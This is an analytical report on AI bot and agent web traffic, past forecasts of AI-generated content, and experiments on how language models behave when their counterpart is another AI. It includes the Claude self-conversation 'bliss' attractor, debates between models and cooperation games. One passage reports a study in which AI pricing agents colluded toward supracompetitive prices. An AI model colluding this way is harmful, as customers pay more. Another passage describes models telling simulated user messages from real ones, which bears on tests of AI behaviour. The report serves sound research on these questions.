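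Cloudflare, HUMAN Security, Thales and DataDome all have a commercial interest in the subject because they sell tools for identifying or blocking bots. Cloudflare also wants to help publishers charge AI companies for access. Their samples consist of their own customers' sites, and in HUMAN Security's data, over 95% of AI-driven traffic went to retail, media and travel. The companies' labels deserve more suspicion than their raw counts, which may still be sound. Cloudflare's own published numbers make it possible to check Prince's claim.

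### Agent traffic in late 2026

HUMAN Security's best-known figure is that agent traffic grew 7,851% in a year, to about 80 times its earlier level. But it started from almost nothing and ended 2025 at 1.7% of AI-driven traffic. The growth also hasn't been steady. Akamai, which runs another large network, saw agent traffic fall in nearly every industry after the shopping week around Cyber Monday 2025, while AI-bot traffic as a whole grew.

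Requests from AI agents grew rapidly again in autumn 2026, after Meta released Muse, an agent that runs a browser on Meta's servers. According to Search Engine Journal's *Meta's Muse Now Sends Most AI Agent Requests One Security Firm Sees*, HUMAN Security counted about 8 times as many agent requests in October as in August, and 2.6 times as many as in September. Muse made 59% of October's requests, and OpenAI's agents made about 30%. These counts exclude crawlers.

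That exclusion makes a large difference in DataDome's figures. Help Net Security's *Half the AI bot traffic hammering your website comes from Meta* (2026) reports that DataDome recorded nearly 25 billion "AI agent" requests in the third quarter, but almost half came from two Meta crawlers. Agentic browsers made 12.5 million requests in August and 58.2 million in September. The September total is about 0.7% of DataDome's monthly average for AI traffic that quarter. If agentic browser requests grew in October at the rate HUMAN Security observed, they would still be under 2% of that average.

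Many requests made for users also fail. Elbeyoglu found that bots fetching pages to answer a user's question received a page for only 24.4% of their requests in October, down from 47.2% in July. Sites refused 34.9% of the requests, and another 18.9% went to addresses that didn't exist. (These figures exclude six countries with unusual data.) Request counts therefore overstate how many pages assistants read. A model may also have to rely more on the sites that accept its requests, which changes its inputs even if nobody publishes anything new.

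### Bot requests and messages to a model

A request to a website usually goes to a web server, an ordinary program that returns a file. When a training crawler fetches a recipe, the recipe may end up in a future model's training data, but no deployed model receives a message from the crawler.

When a user asks a deployed assistant for dinner ideas and it fetches a recipe page, the request adds to bot traffic. The assistant reads the page, but its counterpart is still the user, so the request doesn't add an AI counterpart.

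Agent-to-agent traffic requires that one AI agent's output becomes another AI system's input. Some of it passes through websites, but some never does:

| Interaction | Bot request to a website? | Does a model receive an AI's message? |
|---|---|---|
| A training crawler downloads an article | Yes | No |
| An assistant fetches a page for its user | Yes | No, it receives a document |
| An agent orders shoes through an ordinary checkout form | Yes, though it may pass as human | No |
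| An agent asks a shop's AI support chat about a refund | Yes, though it may pass as human | Yes |
| A coding agent hands part of its task to a helper model | No | Yes |
| Two agents negotiate a delivery date by email | No | Yes |

Training crawlers could therefore double bot traffic without any change in the number of AI counterparts, and Cloudflare's chart would not show an increase in counterparts inside companies' own systems.

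The share of AI counterparts also depends on what is counted. Suppose a person asks an agent for a market report, the agent gives one task to each of five helper models, and each helper sends back one result. Models then receive 11 messages, 10 of which (91%) come from other models. But a count of users' requests would show only the person's request and no AI counterparts.

### Evidence on AI counterparts

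None of these traffic reports counts conversations between agents and models. Their closest data is on which pages agents visit. In HUMAN Security's data for 2025, 77% of agent requests went to product and search pages, 8.8% to account pages, 5% to login and similar pages, and 2.3% to checkout. The data has no category for chats with a support assistant. DataDome's sample of Muse requests implies that about 7% reached forms, but a form submission can go to a database, an employee or a model.

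Traffic data allow a very rough estimate of how often a shop's support chatbot deals with AI agents. In December 2025, AI bots made about 4% of page requests on Cloudflare's network, and HUMAN Security put agents at 1.7% of AI traffic. Multiplying these gives agents about 0.07% of page requests, compared with 47% for people, or about one agent request for every 700 human ones. If agents were as likely as people to open a chat, the chatbot would have met very few of them. Even if agent traffic grew fifty-fold, agents would be only about 7% of the chatbot's counterparts. The true share could be higher in online retail, where agents are most active, and the estimate misses agents that pass as people.

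Companies that run such chatbots could measure the share of AI counterparts much better. Some agents, including Muse, now sign their requests cryptographically using a system called Web Bot Auth. Counting the chats that these agents open would give a lower bound on that share.

Agents make up a much larger share of the users of some programming interfaces, or APIs, through which software exchanges data. Osmonbekov reports that agents issue 70% of the commands for accessing data through the payment company Stripe's API. At Alpaca, which offers stock trading through an API, agents' share of monthly calls apparently rose from single digits in late 2025 to 30% in early 2026. APIs are meant for programs, however, and many of these agents probably replaced a script or a programmer typing commands. Conventional software usually answers their requests.

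The value of the work agents do also appears small so far. Osmonbekov cites an estimate by the research firm PitchBook that agents handle only about 1% of the roughly $20 trillion in work that companies could plausibly give them. The PitchBook analyst Rudy Yang told her that agents can't participate fully in the economy until someone solves the problems of payment and liability. This is some reason to think that agents rarely bargain with each other over real purchases, but it doesn't directly measure how often they do.

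Usage records from the companies that run models would be more direct evidence than web traffic, though common categories can mislead. "Automated use", for example, can include text written by people, as when an insurer's software sends every customer email to a model. A high rate of tool calls is no better a measure, because it shows that models are acting as agents, not that they are dealing with other agents.

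Adoption of communication standards also doesn't show how often models deal with other agents. The Model Context Protocol (MCP) connects models to tools and data, so an increase in its use could mean more database queries. Agent2Agent (A2A) is for messages between agents, so counting those messages would be a better indicator. The number of companies that support A2A shows only that such messages are possible.

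Programming is probably where models most often receive work from other AI systems, since automated review has reportedly overtaken human review in repositories that adopt coding agents. A model reviewing code there may receive AI-written submissions most of the time. It is unclear how common this is elsewhere, because the finding doesn't include the share of all reviews in which both sides were AI systems.

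In hiring, a machine-written application can still come from a person. A model that screens cover letters from Freelancer.com's built-in tool reads machine-written text, but a person chose the job and clicked the button. The applicant is an AI counterpart only when an agent finds the vacancy, applies and answers the recruiter's chatbot by itself. Counts of machine-written letters don't measure how often that happens.

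The number of accounts on Moltbook, a social network meant for AI agents, is an unreliable measure of how much agents interact. One person can register many accounts and tell each of them what to post, and observers have doubted how many of the accounts acted autonomously. A useful count would need to record which posts an agent wrote without specific instructions and which of those another agent's model then read.

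## What has been forecast, and how have the forecasts fared?

Two widely quoted forecasts can now be checked. The first, that AI would generate 90% of online content by 2026, is far above every measured share. The second was that bots would pass people online by the end of 2027, and Cloudflare reported that this had happened in June 2026. Both results depend on what one counts, and so do newer forecasts about AI agents.

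### Where the 90% figure came from

*Facing reality?* (2022), a report on deepfakes by Europol, the European Union's police agency, says experts estimate that "as much as 90% of online content may be synthetically generated by 2026". It defines synthetic media as media generated or manipulated by AI. The 90% figure is usually cited as Europol's estimate. Europol had held foresight sessions with more than 80 law-enforcement experts, but a footnote credits the figure to a 2020 book, Nina Schick's *Deepfakes: The Coming Infocalypse*, without giving a page.

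Schick gave a different version of the forecast in her 2021 interview with Wiblin and Harris, *Nina Schick on disinformation and the rise of synthetic media*. She said some experts she was talking to expected AI to generate up to 90% of online audiovisual content by the end of the decade, which she called a "punchy stat". Riva Media, a speakers' agency, gives a third version in *Nina Schick author, advisor and speaker, specialising in Generative AI*. The headline of Harrison's *Experts: 90% of Online Content Will Be AI-Generated by 2026* then changed Europol's "may" to "will".

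| Version | What it covers | Share | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Schick, April 2021 | Audiovisual content | Up to 90% | End of the decade |
| Riva Media, describing the 2020 book | Online content | Over 90% | 2030 |
| Europol, April 2022 | Online content | As much as 90%, "may" | 2026 |
| Harrison's headline | Online content | 90%, "will" | 2026 |

Europol's source for the year 2026 is unclear. Schick's book may contain an earlier date for some kinds of media, or Europol may have misread it. Either way, Schick's own description from a year before Europol's report covers less content and allows several more years.

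None of these versions includes a measurement of how much content was synthetic at the time or a method for projecting it. Some of the people behind the figure may also have had a commercial interest. According to SAG-AFTRA's *Nina Schick*, Schick advises Synthesia, which sells AI-generated video, and Truepic, which sells tools for authenticating media. In October 2025, Synthesia's chief executive recalled in *The chaotic future of AI video is coming soon* (Riparbelli, 2025) that five years earlier, at about the time the book came out, he had predicted that 95% of internet content would be AI-generated by 2025. He added that the current share is hard to measure but will approach 95% "in the coming years". He may have been one of Schick's unnamed experts, though that is a guess.

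### How far off was it?

The forecast was nearly four times the estimated machine-written share of all web pages in August 2026, which was about 24%. The share of new articles was closer to the forecast, at about half. The highest measured share is from Ahrefs, which found some AI content in 74% of new pages, a loose standard that is arguably the nearest to Europol's "generated or manipulated". That figure is still 16 points below the forecast, and it excludes everything published before 2025. Axios also notes that some paywalled sites, which presumably publish mostly human writing, block the archive that Graphite samples, so the true share of new articles may be lower than Graphite's estimate.

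These measurements all cover text, while Schick was talking about sound and video. The music service Deezer said in April 2026 that 44% of new songs uploaded to it were AI-generated, as SiliconANGLE reports. That is again about half of new material, and her version of the forecast runs to the end of the decade. If "manipulated" is read very broadly, most new photographs might already qualify, because phone cameras routinely process pictures with machine learning, but the forecast would then have little to do with generative AI.

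Europol's version was also implausible because old pages stay online. Suppose AI had written every new page since ChatGPT's release. By the earlier relation between stock and flow, AI's share of all pages online after *t* years would be 1 − e^(−*rt*), where *r* is the number of new pages per year as a fraction of the web. Reaching 90% by the end of 2026 would have required an *r* of about 56%, compared with the 9% to 42% that existing studies imply. If people had written any of the new pages, *r* would have had to be higher.

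### Prince's forecast of the crossover

OECD's *Cloudflare CEO Predicts AI Bots Will Surpass Human Web Traffic by 2027* (2026) reported Matthew Prince's forecast on March 19, 2026. On June 3, Prince announced that bot traffic had surpassed human traffic. He wrote in the post, quoted in FlowingData's *Bot traffic surpasses human traffic* (2026), that he had first expected this at the end of 2027 and had later revised his estimate to early 2027. By Cloudflare's own account, then, it happened 7 to 18 months earlier than he had forecast.

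Other counts lead to other verdicts:

| What one counts | Bots compared with people | Prince's forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Requests for web pages (HTML), Cloudflare | Already ahead at the start of 2025 | Overtaken before he made it |
| All requests, Cloudflare | 34.8% of requests in June 2026 | Still open |
| AI bots only, requests for web pages, Cloudflare | 4.2% of requests in 2025 | Still open |
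| Traffic detected by Thales | Ahead since 2023 | Overtaken before he made it |

The third row matters because the OECD entry refers to "AI bot traffic" exceeding human traffic. The entry's summary is labeled as AI-generated, so the wording may not be Prince's, but many readers will have understood the forecast to mean AI bot traffic.

The date when bots overtook people in page requests is a poor test of forecasting skill. Bots' share has mostly moved between 50% and the low 60s since the start of 2025, and a few points either way can shift that date by many months. The date also varies by region. In June, bots made 68.6% of requests in North America, while people were still ahead in Asia, Oceania and South America, according to SiliconANGLE. In IBM's *The web's top user?*, the engineer Rynne Whitnah calls the overall change "a bit of a shift, but not a seismic one". She says that Google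 probably also lowers the human count by storing copies of some pages and serving them to readers itself.

Comparing bot shares based on different counts can make growth look much faster than it is. FlowingData compares the June announcement with a bot share of 30% nine months earlier and asks whether the share will be 90% next year. The 30% almost certainly refers to all requests, since bots made more than half of page requests throughout 2025. The share of all requests in June was 34.8%, a rise of about 5 percentage points.

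At that pace, bots would reach half of all requests in late 2028. Projecting the rise from June to October, when their share was 39.3%, gives August 2027 instead. About two points of the October share probably come from a change in how Cloudflare classifies requests, and excluding them moves the date to about March 2028. By this broader measure, Prince's original guess of late 2027 may turn out to be quite good.

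Prince has since made the broader claim, telling investors on Cloudflare's second-quarter earnings call that more than half of the traffic across its network was not human (Cloudflare, 2026). That doesn't match Cloudflare's public figure for all requests in June, unless the company was using another measure.

### A thousand bot requests for every human one

Cloudflare's newest forecast is much bolder. On an earnings call in August 2026, its chief financial officer, Thomas Seifert, said that non-human traffic could be up to 1,000 times human traffic in five years if current trends continue. TechRadar's *Cloudflare chief says humans will soon be 'a rounding error'* also quotes his caveat that "I have called it wrong at every point along the way". A profile in *Cloudflare Day 2026* (2026) attributes the same ratio to Prince in June.

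Seifert didn't specify which trends he meant, but extrapolating Cloudflare's published shares gives a bot-to-human ratio far below 1,000. Bots made 1.35 page requests for every human one in June 2026, only about 4% above the 2025 average. That ratio would have to grow 3.7-fold every year to reach 1,000 by 2031. For all requests, the ratio rose from 0.43 to 0.53 in nine months. Five more years at that rate would bring it to about 2.3.

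The forecast must therefore rely on some small part of the traffic that is growing very fast. Suppose AI agents now make one request for every 100 by people, human traffic stays constant, and agent traffic multiplies by the same factor each year (all invented numbers):

| Yearly growth in agent requests | Agent requests per human request after five years |
|---|---|
| 3-fold | 2.4 |
| 5-fold | 31 |
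| 10-fold | 1,000 |
| 15-fold | About 7,600 |

Fetching pages for users grew more than 15-fold on Cloudflare's network in 2025, so 10-fold growth in a single year isn't absurd. But the forecast requires that growth five years in a row, long after the base has stopped being tiny and growth has become harder. Changing the yearly factor from 10 to 5 makes the five-year result 32 times smaller.

Cloudflare benefits if customers and investors believe in rapid growth. In its *Q1 2026 Earnings Call* (2026), Seifert said AI was shaping up to be the biggest tailwind its network had ever had, and Prince mentioned talks with a customer about charging AI crawlers. Cloudflare's spending plans are less dramatic, since in both May and August it expected to spend 14% to 15% of its 2026 revenue on its network. This is weak evidence about 2031, because a one-year plan need not reflect a five-year forecast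 and page requests cost little to serve compared with video.

The forecast also covers all automated requests, not just exchanges between agents, so it could come true without deployed models encountering any more AI counterparts.

### Agents that work and buy

Even estimates of what agents contribute to the economy today differ widely. PitchBook estimates that agents handle about 1% of $20 trillion in possible work, or about $200 billion. Osmonbekov also cites the startup Forsy, which puts the economic value of deployed agents at $36 billion a year. The two quantities aren't the same, since the value of a task may be much larger than what an agent adds to it, but a forecaster could reasonably start from either.

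Small differences in growth then widen the gap. A value that doubles every year for four years grows 16-fold, and one that triples every year grows 81-fold. Doubling Forsy's figure every year gives about $0.6 trillion in 2030. Tripling PitchBook's gives about $16 trillion, or most of the work that PitchBook thinks agents could plausibly do. Neither company made these calculations, which illustrate how much the result depends on the starting figure and the growth rate.

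Rudy Yang, an analyst at PitchBook, expects companies to offer more tools designed for agents, which will let agents do more work and so lead companies to build still more tools. Osmonbekov's account gives no number or date for this forecast. According to IBM, Ambhi Ganesan of IBM Consulting expects shopping by agents to change the balance of bots and people eventually, but thinks changes in online advertising will have a more immediate effect. Both companies have some commercial interest in the subject, since PitchBook sells research to investors and IBM sells software for building agents.

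None of these figures counts exchanges between agents:

| Figure | Date | What it counts | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cloudflare, up to 1,000 to 1 by 2031 | August 2026 | Non-human traffic compared with human traffic | Continuation of unspecified trends |
| PitchBook, about 1% of $20 trillion | July 2026 | Work that agents handle now | The firm's own estimate |
| Forsy, $36 billion a year | Reported July 2026 | Economic value from deployed agents now | Current yearly rate |

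A forecast of agent purchases wouldn't help much either, since an agent can buy something without dealing with another AI system. It can also haggle with a seller's agent for 50 messages and buy nothing. The number of agents is also a poor guide, because it depends on whether each short-lived helper is defined as an agent.

Much of the growth in exchanges may happen inside companies, where none of these measures would capture it. Prince said in Cloudflare's *Q1 2026 Earnings Call* that 97% of the company's research and development staff use AI coding tools and that AI agents review all the code they contribute to production. A useful forecast would start from logs of the messages such agents exchange and the chats agents open with other companies' assistants.

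### Two paths to 2030 for the web

The machine-written share of web pages has a better-measured starting point, but its future is still very uncertain. The following calculation, which is an illustration and not a prediction, starts from a share of 24% in August 2026 and the recent growth of 8.1 percentage points a year.

The simplest assumption is that this growth continues in a straight line. The alternative is that growth slows as the share approaches a ceiling of 50%, roughly the share of new articles that Graphite classifies as mostly AI-generated. If growth is proportional to the remaining distance, and starts at 8.1 points a year, then the share in percent after *t* years is

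s(t) = 50 − 26 · e^(−0.31t)

| August of | Straight line | Ceiling of 50% |
|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 24% | 24% |
| 2027 | 32% | 31% |
| 2028 | 40% | 36% |
| 2029 | 48% | 40% |
| 2030 | 56% | 43% |

Machines would have written most of the web's pages by 2030 on the first path but not on the second. The paths differ by only about one percentage point in 2027, and a change in the detectors' error rates could easily move the estimate by more than that, so another year of data would hardly help to choose between them.

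Raising the ceiling from 50% to 70% only increases the projected 2030 share from 43% to 47%. The growth rate matters more. If growth fell back to the 4.6 points a year of 2023 and 2024 and stayed there, the 2030 share would be 42%, almost the same as with the 50% ceiling, although the two paths would diverge later. Linear growth at the recent rate wouldn't reach Europol's 90% until late 2034, and it would pass 100% in early 2036, so it can't continue indefinitely.

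The 50% ceiling is also a guess. It comes from English articles, while the 24% covers pages in all languages, and the AI-generated share of new articles could start rising again.

### Blocking, cost and disclosure

Since July 2025, Cloudflare has blocked AI training crawlers by default on domains new to its network. Even so, Weiss and colleagues report that training's share of identified crawler requests rose from 22% in spring 2025 to 52% in June 2026. This doesn't show that blocking fails, because the share could rise if other crawling declined. Refused requests can also still be counted, so blocking may reduce what models read without reducing measured bot traffic.

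Charging for access could reduce or increase traffic from crawlers and agents. Cloudflare has announced a service that lets sites sell access to their pages and data, and another that lets agents pay. A price would discourage crawlers that fetch the same page repeatedly. But Yang considers payments one of the main obstacles to agents taking part in the economy, so a working payment system could increase agent traffic. Licensing might reduce requests without reducing what models take in, because a company that receives a publisher's archive directly has less reason to crawl it. Weiss and colleagues count more than 50 agreements between publishers and AI companies since 2023.

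Each request also costs money, both for the site that serves the page and for the company whose model reads it. If human traffic stayed constant, Seifert's ratio of 1,000 would mean about 425 times as many total page requests as in June 2026. A site that now spends $100 a month on serving pages would spend over $42,000 if the cost per request stayed the same. In SiliconANGLE's example, a chatbot searches up to 5,000 sites for a pair of shoes. If the model read 1,000 tokens from each site, it would use up to 5 million tokens, which at an assumed price of $1 per million is up to $5 for one shopping question. Companies will probably find cheaper methods, such as reading only the best few results or reusing a stored index, and these would also mean fewer requests than a simple projection suggests.

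Disclosure rules are likely to affect the measurement of AI-generated content and AI counterparts more than their growth. The EU's AI Act requires providers to design chatbots and similar systems so that people know they are dealing with AI, and to mark generated content in a form that software can detect. If companies complied and the marks survived editing, researchers could count machine-written text with far fewer assumptions. But the duty to inform applies to systems that deal with people, so an agent negotiating only with another company's AI system may not have to identify itself.

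Bot operators could also declare what each crawler is for. Weiss and colleagues want mixed-use bots, which combine search with AI training or agent use, to fall to zero percent of crawler activity by mid-2027. These bots still made up 39.3% in October 2026, and Cloudflare can't reach the target without Google, whose main crawler is one of them.

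## How do models behave when the other party is an AI?

Two copies of a model that talk without a task tend to become repetitive, and an agent that bargains against a stronger model usually gets a somewhat worse price. It is less clear whether models behave differently because the other party is an AI, since most experiments pair AI systems with each other and include no human counterpart for comparison. The few experiments that vary only the partner's identity either measure how people react to AI or compare one AI label with another.

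### What an AI counterpart changes

An AI counterpart can reply within seconds and run all day. A person who takes a minute per reply and works for eight hours can send 480 messages in a day, while an agent that takes five seconds per reply and runs for 24 hours can send 17,280. A behavior that appears only after 50 turns would rarely matter in chats with people, but it could come up many times a day between agents.

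The counterpart may also be a copy of the same model, in which case both may well overlook the same errors. Suppose two parties check a contract and each misses 10% of the errors. If their mistakes are independent, only 1% of the errors will get past both. If the parties are copies of one model, that share could be as high as 10%.

Each reply also becomes the next input, so small tendencies can compound. Let x be the strength of some trait in a message, such as how effusively it thanks the other party. If each reply echoes the trait with strength g and adds a little of its own, b, then

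x(next) = b + g · x

When g is below 1, the trait settles at b / (1 − g). With b = 1, that is 2 for g = 0.5 and 10 for g = 0.9. When g is 1 or more, the trait keeps growing until something else stops it. With two different parties, the product of their g values decides the outcome. A model with g = 1.2 that talks to a person with g = 0.5 has a product of 0.6, and the conversation stays calm. Two copies of the model have a product of 1.44, and it escalates. (All these numbers are invented.)

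### Two copies of one model in conversation

Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4, a May 2025 report on the model's testing, analyzes 200 conversations in which Anthropic connected two instances of a Claude model and gave them no task. Each conversation lasted 30 turns. In 90% to 100% of them, the two instances soon began to discuss consciousness or their own existence. They went on to thank each other profusely, and by turn 30 most conversations had turned to themes of cosmic unity, often with emoji or near-silence instead of sentences. The word "consciousness" appeared 96 times in the average transcript, and one transcript contained the same spiral emoji 2,725 times.

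Anthropic calls this end state the "spiritual bliss" attractor. An attractor is a state that a process tends to reach from many starting points. A researcher interviewed in Asterisk's *Claude Finds God* recalls being struck that every conversation seemed to follow a very similar pattern.

The result is partly due to the setup, which forced the conversations to continue. When Anthropic let the instances end the conversation at any point, they stopped after about seven turns, usually after discussing philosophy and expressing thanks but before producing any spiritual content. Even in automated safety tests that gave Claude Opus 4 a specific task or role, about 13% of interactions reached the same spiritual state within 50 turns.

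The system card contains a loose comparison with human users, though no matching test. Anthropic screened 250,000 conversations between early users and a preliminary version of the model for signs of extreme happiness, and found 1,787. Joyful discussions of consciousness made up 3.87% of those, or about 0.03% of all the conversations. That is far below the figure of over 90% with an AI counterpart, but the comparison can't show how much of the gap comes from the counterpart, because the users mostly brought their own tasks and Anthropic screened for emotion, not topic.

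Anthropic repeated the experiment with several models in the April 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview, again running 200 conversations of 30 turns for each, and found that newer models behaved differently. Consciousness was the main topic in 72% of Claude Sonnet 4's conversations but in fewer than 5% of those by Claude Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview. Claude Opus 4.1 ended 32% of its conversations in the bliss state, while models from the 4.5 generation onward never did.

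The newer models still get stuck, though. Conversations ended in exchanges of single emoji 66% of the time with Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 57% of the time with Opus 4.6. With Mythos Preview, 55% ended in coherent but circular talk about being unable to end the conversation. Some pairs started by inventing a small task or question to pursue, but drifted away from it within a few turns. Models have lost direction in these conversations for several generations, but how the conversations end depends on the model version. All of these tests covered Claude models without an outside goal, which is an unusual way to use an agent.

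### Conversations between different models

Ko and Geiping (2026), in *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations*, compared pairs of identical models with pairs of different models in 20-turn debates on 20 controversial topics, with one side for and one against. The models included GPT-4o mini, GPT-4.1 nano, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Claude Haiku 4.5, Grok 4.1, and versions of Qwen 3.5 and Nemotron 3. To compare the replies, they converted each one into 384 numbers representing its content and style, then subtracted the average for its topic.

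When a model debated itself, its final replies tended to fall in a region distinct from other models' replies. When two different models debated, each usually moved toward the other's region, but by different amounts. Claude Haiku 4.5 changed little and strongly influenced its partners, while GPT-4.1 nano was easily influenced. Haiku's partners also began to comment on the conversation itself, which is consistent with Anthropic's finding that such commentary was the main subject in half of Haiku's conversations with copies of itself.

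One of the paper's measures is weaker evidence than it appears. To show that each model has its own region, Ko and Geiping divide the average squared distance to the nearest other model's endpoints by the spread of the model's own endpoints, and treat any score above 1 as a sign of separation. Let W(A) and W(B) be the spreads of the two sets of endpoints and D the distance between their centers. The score then works out to

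S = [W(A) + W(B) + D²] / W(A) = 1 + [W(B) + D²] / W(A)

The score can't be below 1, and two models with identical endpoints would score 2. Four of the eight listed models scored between 1.50 and 1.84, so for each of them, the center of the nearest other model's region was closer than the model's own typical spread. The repeat runs are more convincing, because the debates ended in similar regions when the researchers gave both sides a neutral role and when they repeated selected debates with different random seeds.

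A buildup of small biases over turns is only a possible explanation. Ko and Geiping mention it in their review of the Claude results and call the phenomenon poorly understood. (They write that over 90% of the Claude conversations went through the whole progression, but Anthropic's figure covers only the initial turn to philosophy.) Their own experiment shows that it matters which AI a model talks to. It had no human debaters, so it can't show whether a person would have influenced the models more or less than an AI did.

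### Changing only the partner's identity

A controlled comparison keeps the task fixed and changes only who the counterpart is, or who the model is told it is. Long and Teplica (2025), in *The AI in the Mirror*, came close to this with a public goods game, a standard test of cooperation. In each of 20 rounds, two players receive 10 points and decide how many to put into a common pot. The pot grows by 60% and the players split it equally. If a player contributes C points and both together contribute T, the player's gain for the round is

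(10 − C) + 1.6 · T / 2

A player gets back only 0.8 points for each point they contribute, so a selfish player does best by keeping everything. But two players who both contribute everything get 16 points each, compared with 10 each if both keep everything.

GPT-4o played against Claude Sonnet 4, and Llama 4 Maverick played against Qwen3 235B. In one condition, the prompt described the opponent as another AI agent. In the other it falsely named the model itself, so that GPT-4o read that it was playing GPT-4o. The prompts also told each model to pursue the common good, to maximize its own points, or neither. Each combination ran for 100 games. The researchers then repeated the experiment with reworded prompts. This table shows how many more points per round (out of 10) a model contributed when the prompt named the model itself:

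| Instructions to both players | GPT-4o | Sonnet 4 | Llama 4 Maverick | Qwen3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common good, first version | −2.3 | −0.4 | −1.1 | −2.8 |
| Common good, reworded | −0.5 | −0.3 | +0.4 | −0.1 |
| Neutral, first version | +0.5 | +0.5 | +0.2 | +0.1 |
| Neutral, reworded | +0.3 | +0.2 | −0.2 | −0.4 |
| Selfish, first version | +3.0 | +3.3 | +2.0 | +2.6 |
| Selfish, reworded | +0.1 | +0.5 | −0.5 | −0.6 |

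In the first version, the label led models with selfish instructions to contribute more and models with cooperative instructions to contribute less. (According to the paper's text, contributions fell in both cases, but its table shows a rise for selfish pairs.) A selfish player has some reason to contribute if it expects the opponent to reason the same way and match its contributions, but that doesn't explain why cooperative players gave less.

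Most of the effect disappeared in the reworded version. Across all nine combinations of instructions and all four models, the average size of the change fell from 1.8 points to 0.4. The second version changed the wording, stopped repeating the rules and the opponent's name in every round, and stopped asking for the model's reasoning before its move. Any of these changes could be responsible. Sonnet 4 had rarely commented on the repeated text in the first version, but it once counted a "SEVENTH reminder" of the rules.

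Both labels in this experiment describe an AI, so it doesn't test whether a model treats people differently from AIs. It does show that a few words about the opponent can shift contributions by 3 points out of 10, and that the shift may not hold under a different prompt. A comparison between "a person" and "an AI agent" that used only one prompt wording would also leave open whether its result held under others.

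Other experiments include both human and AI partners but measure how people behave. In *Playing Against the Machine* (2026), 234 people played a repeated prisoner's dilemma against either a chatbot based on GPT-5.2 or another person. The software, payoffs and communication rules were the same in the comparison between the two kinds of partner, so it is a clean test of how people respond to an AI partner.

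Barak and Costa-Gomes (2025), in *Humans expect rationality and cooperation from LLM opponents in strategic games*, had people play a guessing game for real money. Each player picks a number, and whoever comes closest to a fixed fraction of the average wins. If everyone reasons this through fully, everyone picks zero. The same people chose significantly lower numbers against language models than against other people, mainly because more of them chose zero. Those players cited the models' reasoning ability and, to the researchers' surprise, their willingness to cooperate.

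These results come from human subjects, but they matter for deployed models because people may act differently when they know the other side is an AI than when they think it is a person. Records of people dealing with each other are therefore an imperfect guide to how people will deal with a model.

### Can a model tell who it is dealing with?

Even without a label, a model may react to its counterpart being an AI if the messages reveal it. Anthropic tested whether models could tell imitated user messages from real ones, using transcripts from its programming tool, Claude Code. A model rewrote the user's messages from summaries, and the same model then had to judge which version of a transcript contained the real human messages. Of the four models tested (Claude Haiku 4.5, Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview), the more capable ones were better at spotting the imitations, and this ability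 improved faster than the ability to write convincing ones. Haiku 4.5 mistook some human habits, such as typos and commands without explanation, for signs of AI writing.

So a researcher can't create a "human" condition just by leaving out the word "AI", at least with the most capable models. A good test would vary the label and the messages separately:

| | The prompt says "a person" | The prompt says "an AI agent" |
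|---|---|---|
| A person wrote the messages | A | B |
| A model wrote the messages | C | D |

If each letter stands for the average result in that cell, the effect of the label is ½[(B − A) + (D − C)] and the effect of the messages is ½[(C − A) + (D − B)]. In a game without conversation, a fixed program could play the opponent's moves in every cell, so that only the label varies. None of the experiments above does this with models as the subjects, although it would take few resources.

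Anthropic staff informally observed Mythos Preview assigning work to subagents, the helper models it starts for parts of a task. Some of them found its instructions disrespectful. It used "shouty" or dismissive commands, explained trivial points at length and left out necessary context. Anthropic suggests that curt commands may be efficient, and says it wants to monitor the habit. The observation doesn't show whether the model behaved this way because the other party was an AI, since assigning work to a helper is also a different task from reporting to a user. Mythos Preview coordinated well in some cases. When a subagent returned incorrect information, Mythos Preview noticed, worked out why, and fixed the underlying problem instead of just trying again.

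### Cooperation in repeated games

Most research on cooperation uses the prisoner's dilemma. Two players each choose to cooperate or defect. Each player scores higher by defecting, whatever the other does, but both score higher if both cooperate than if both defect. When the same players meet repeatedly, cooperating can be the better choice because each can punish the other later for defecting.

Several studies find that models cooperate more than people. *Divergent Minds, Convergent Baselines* (2026), which collects comparisons of models and people, lists a 2023 experiment in which GPT-3.5 cooperated 65% of the time in a single round, compared with 37% for people. *Modeling Human Behavior in the Prisoner's Dilemma with Large Language Models* (2026) compares cooperation with fixed and changing partners. People's cooperation fell from 56.1% with a fixed partner to 28.5% when partners changed.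 Several models cooperated at a high rate in both cases, while versions of Phi and Llama varied more from round to round.

A high default rate of cooperation would help two models work together, even if they never meet again. It would also make them easy to exploit by a person or another AI that defects.

Other results point the opposite way. In *Collaboration and Conflict between Humans and Language Models* (2025), the best-performing model adapted faster than people when an opponent changed its strategy, but people cooperated more in the long run. Only ten people took part, so the comparison is weak. *Playing Against the Machine* cites a 2025 finding that GPT-4 tends not to forgive a single defection and ignores how likely the game is to continue, a factor that matters a great deal to people. Long and Teplica cite another 2025 study, by Piedrahita and colleagues, in which seven models played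 15 rounds of a public goods game. Reasoning models, such as OpenAI's o1 series, often kept their points, while the others mostly cooperated.

These differences may come partly from how well a model predicts its opponent. *Discovering Differences in Strategic Behavior Between Humans and LLMs* (2026) fitted short programs to the choices of people and models in repeated games. The program that best fit Gemini 2.5 Pro's choices tracked the opponent in a more sophisticated way than the program that best fit people's choices. A model that predicts its opponent well could use those predictions to keep cooperation going or to exploit a partner who always cooperates.

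Whether cooperation between AI systems is desirable depends on who else it affects. *Divergent Minds, Convergent Baselines* also lists a 2024 study of collusion in which AI agents set prices for competing sellers. The agents reached "supracompetitive" prices, which are higher than competing sellers would set if each maximized its own profit in a single round. This would count as successful cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma, but here it makes customers pay more. The study compared the agents only with a theoretical benchmark, not with human sellers, so it doesn't show that AI sellers collude more than people do.

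### Simulated markets

Researchers at Microsoft built a larger test, *Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025), in which AI agents represented both buyers and sellers. The artificial customers wanted particular items from restaurants or building contractors, along with features such as outdoor seating. Each customer's agent searched for businesses, exchanged messages with the businesses' agents and paid for one of the offers. The larger of the two markets had 100 customers and 300 businesses.

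The customer's benefit from a purchase is

utility = value × fit − price

Fit is 1 if the purchase meets every requirement and 0 otherwise, and the value is twice the average price of the desired items. If a meal usually costs $11, buying the right one for $10 gains $12, and buying one for $10 at a restaurant without the required outdoor seating loses $10. An agent therefore has to ask about features as well as look for a low price.

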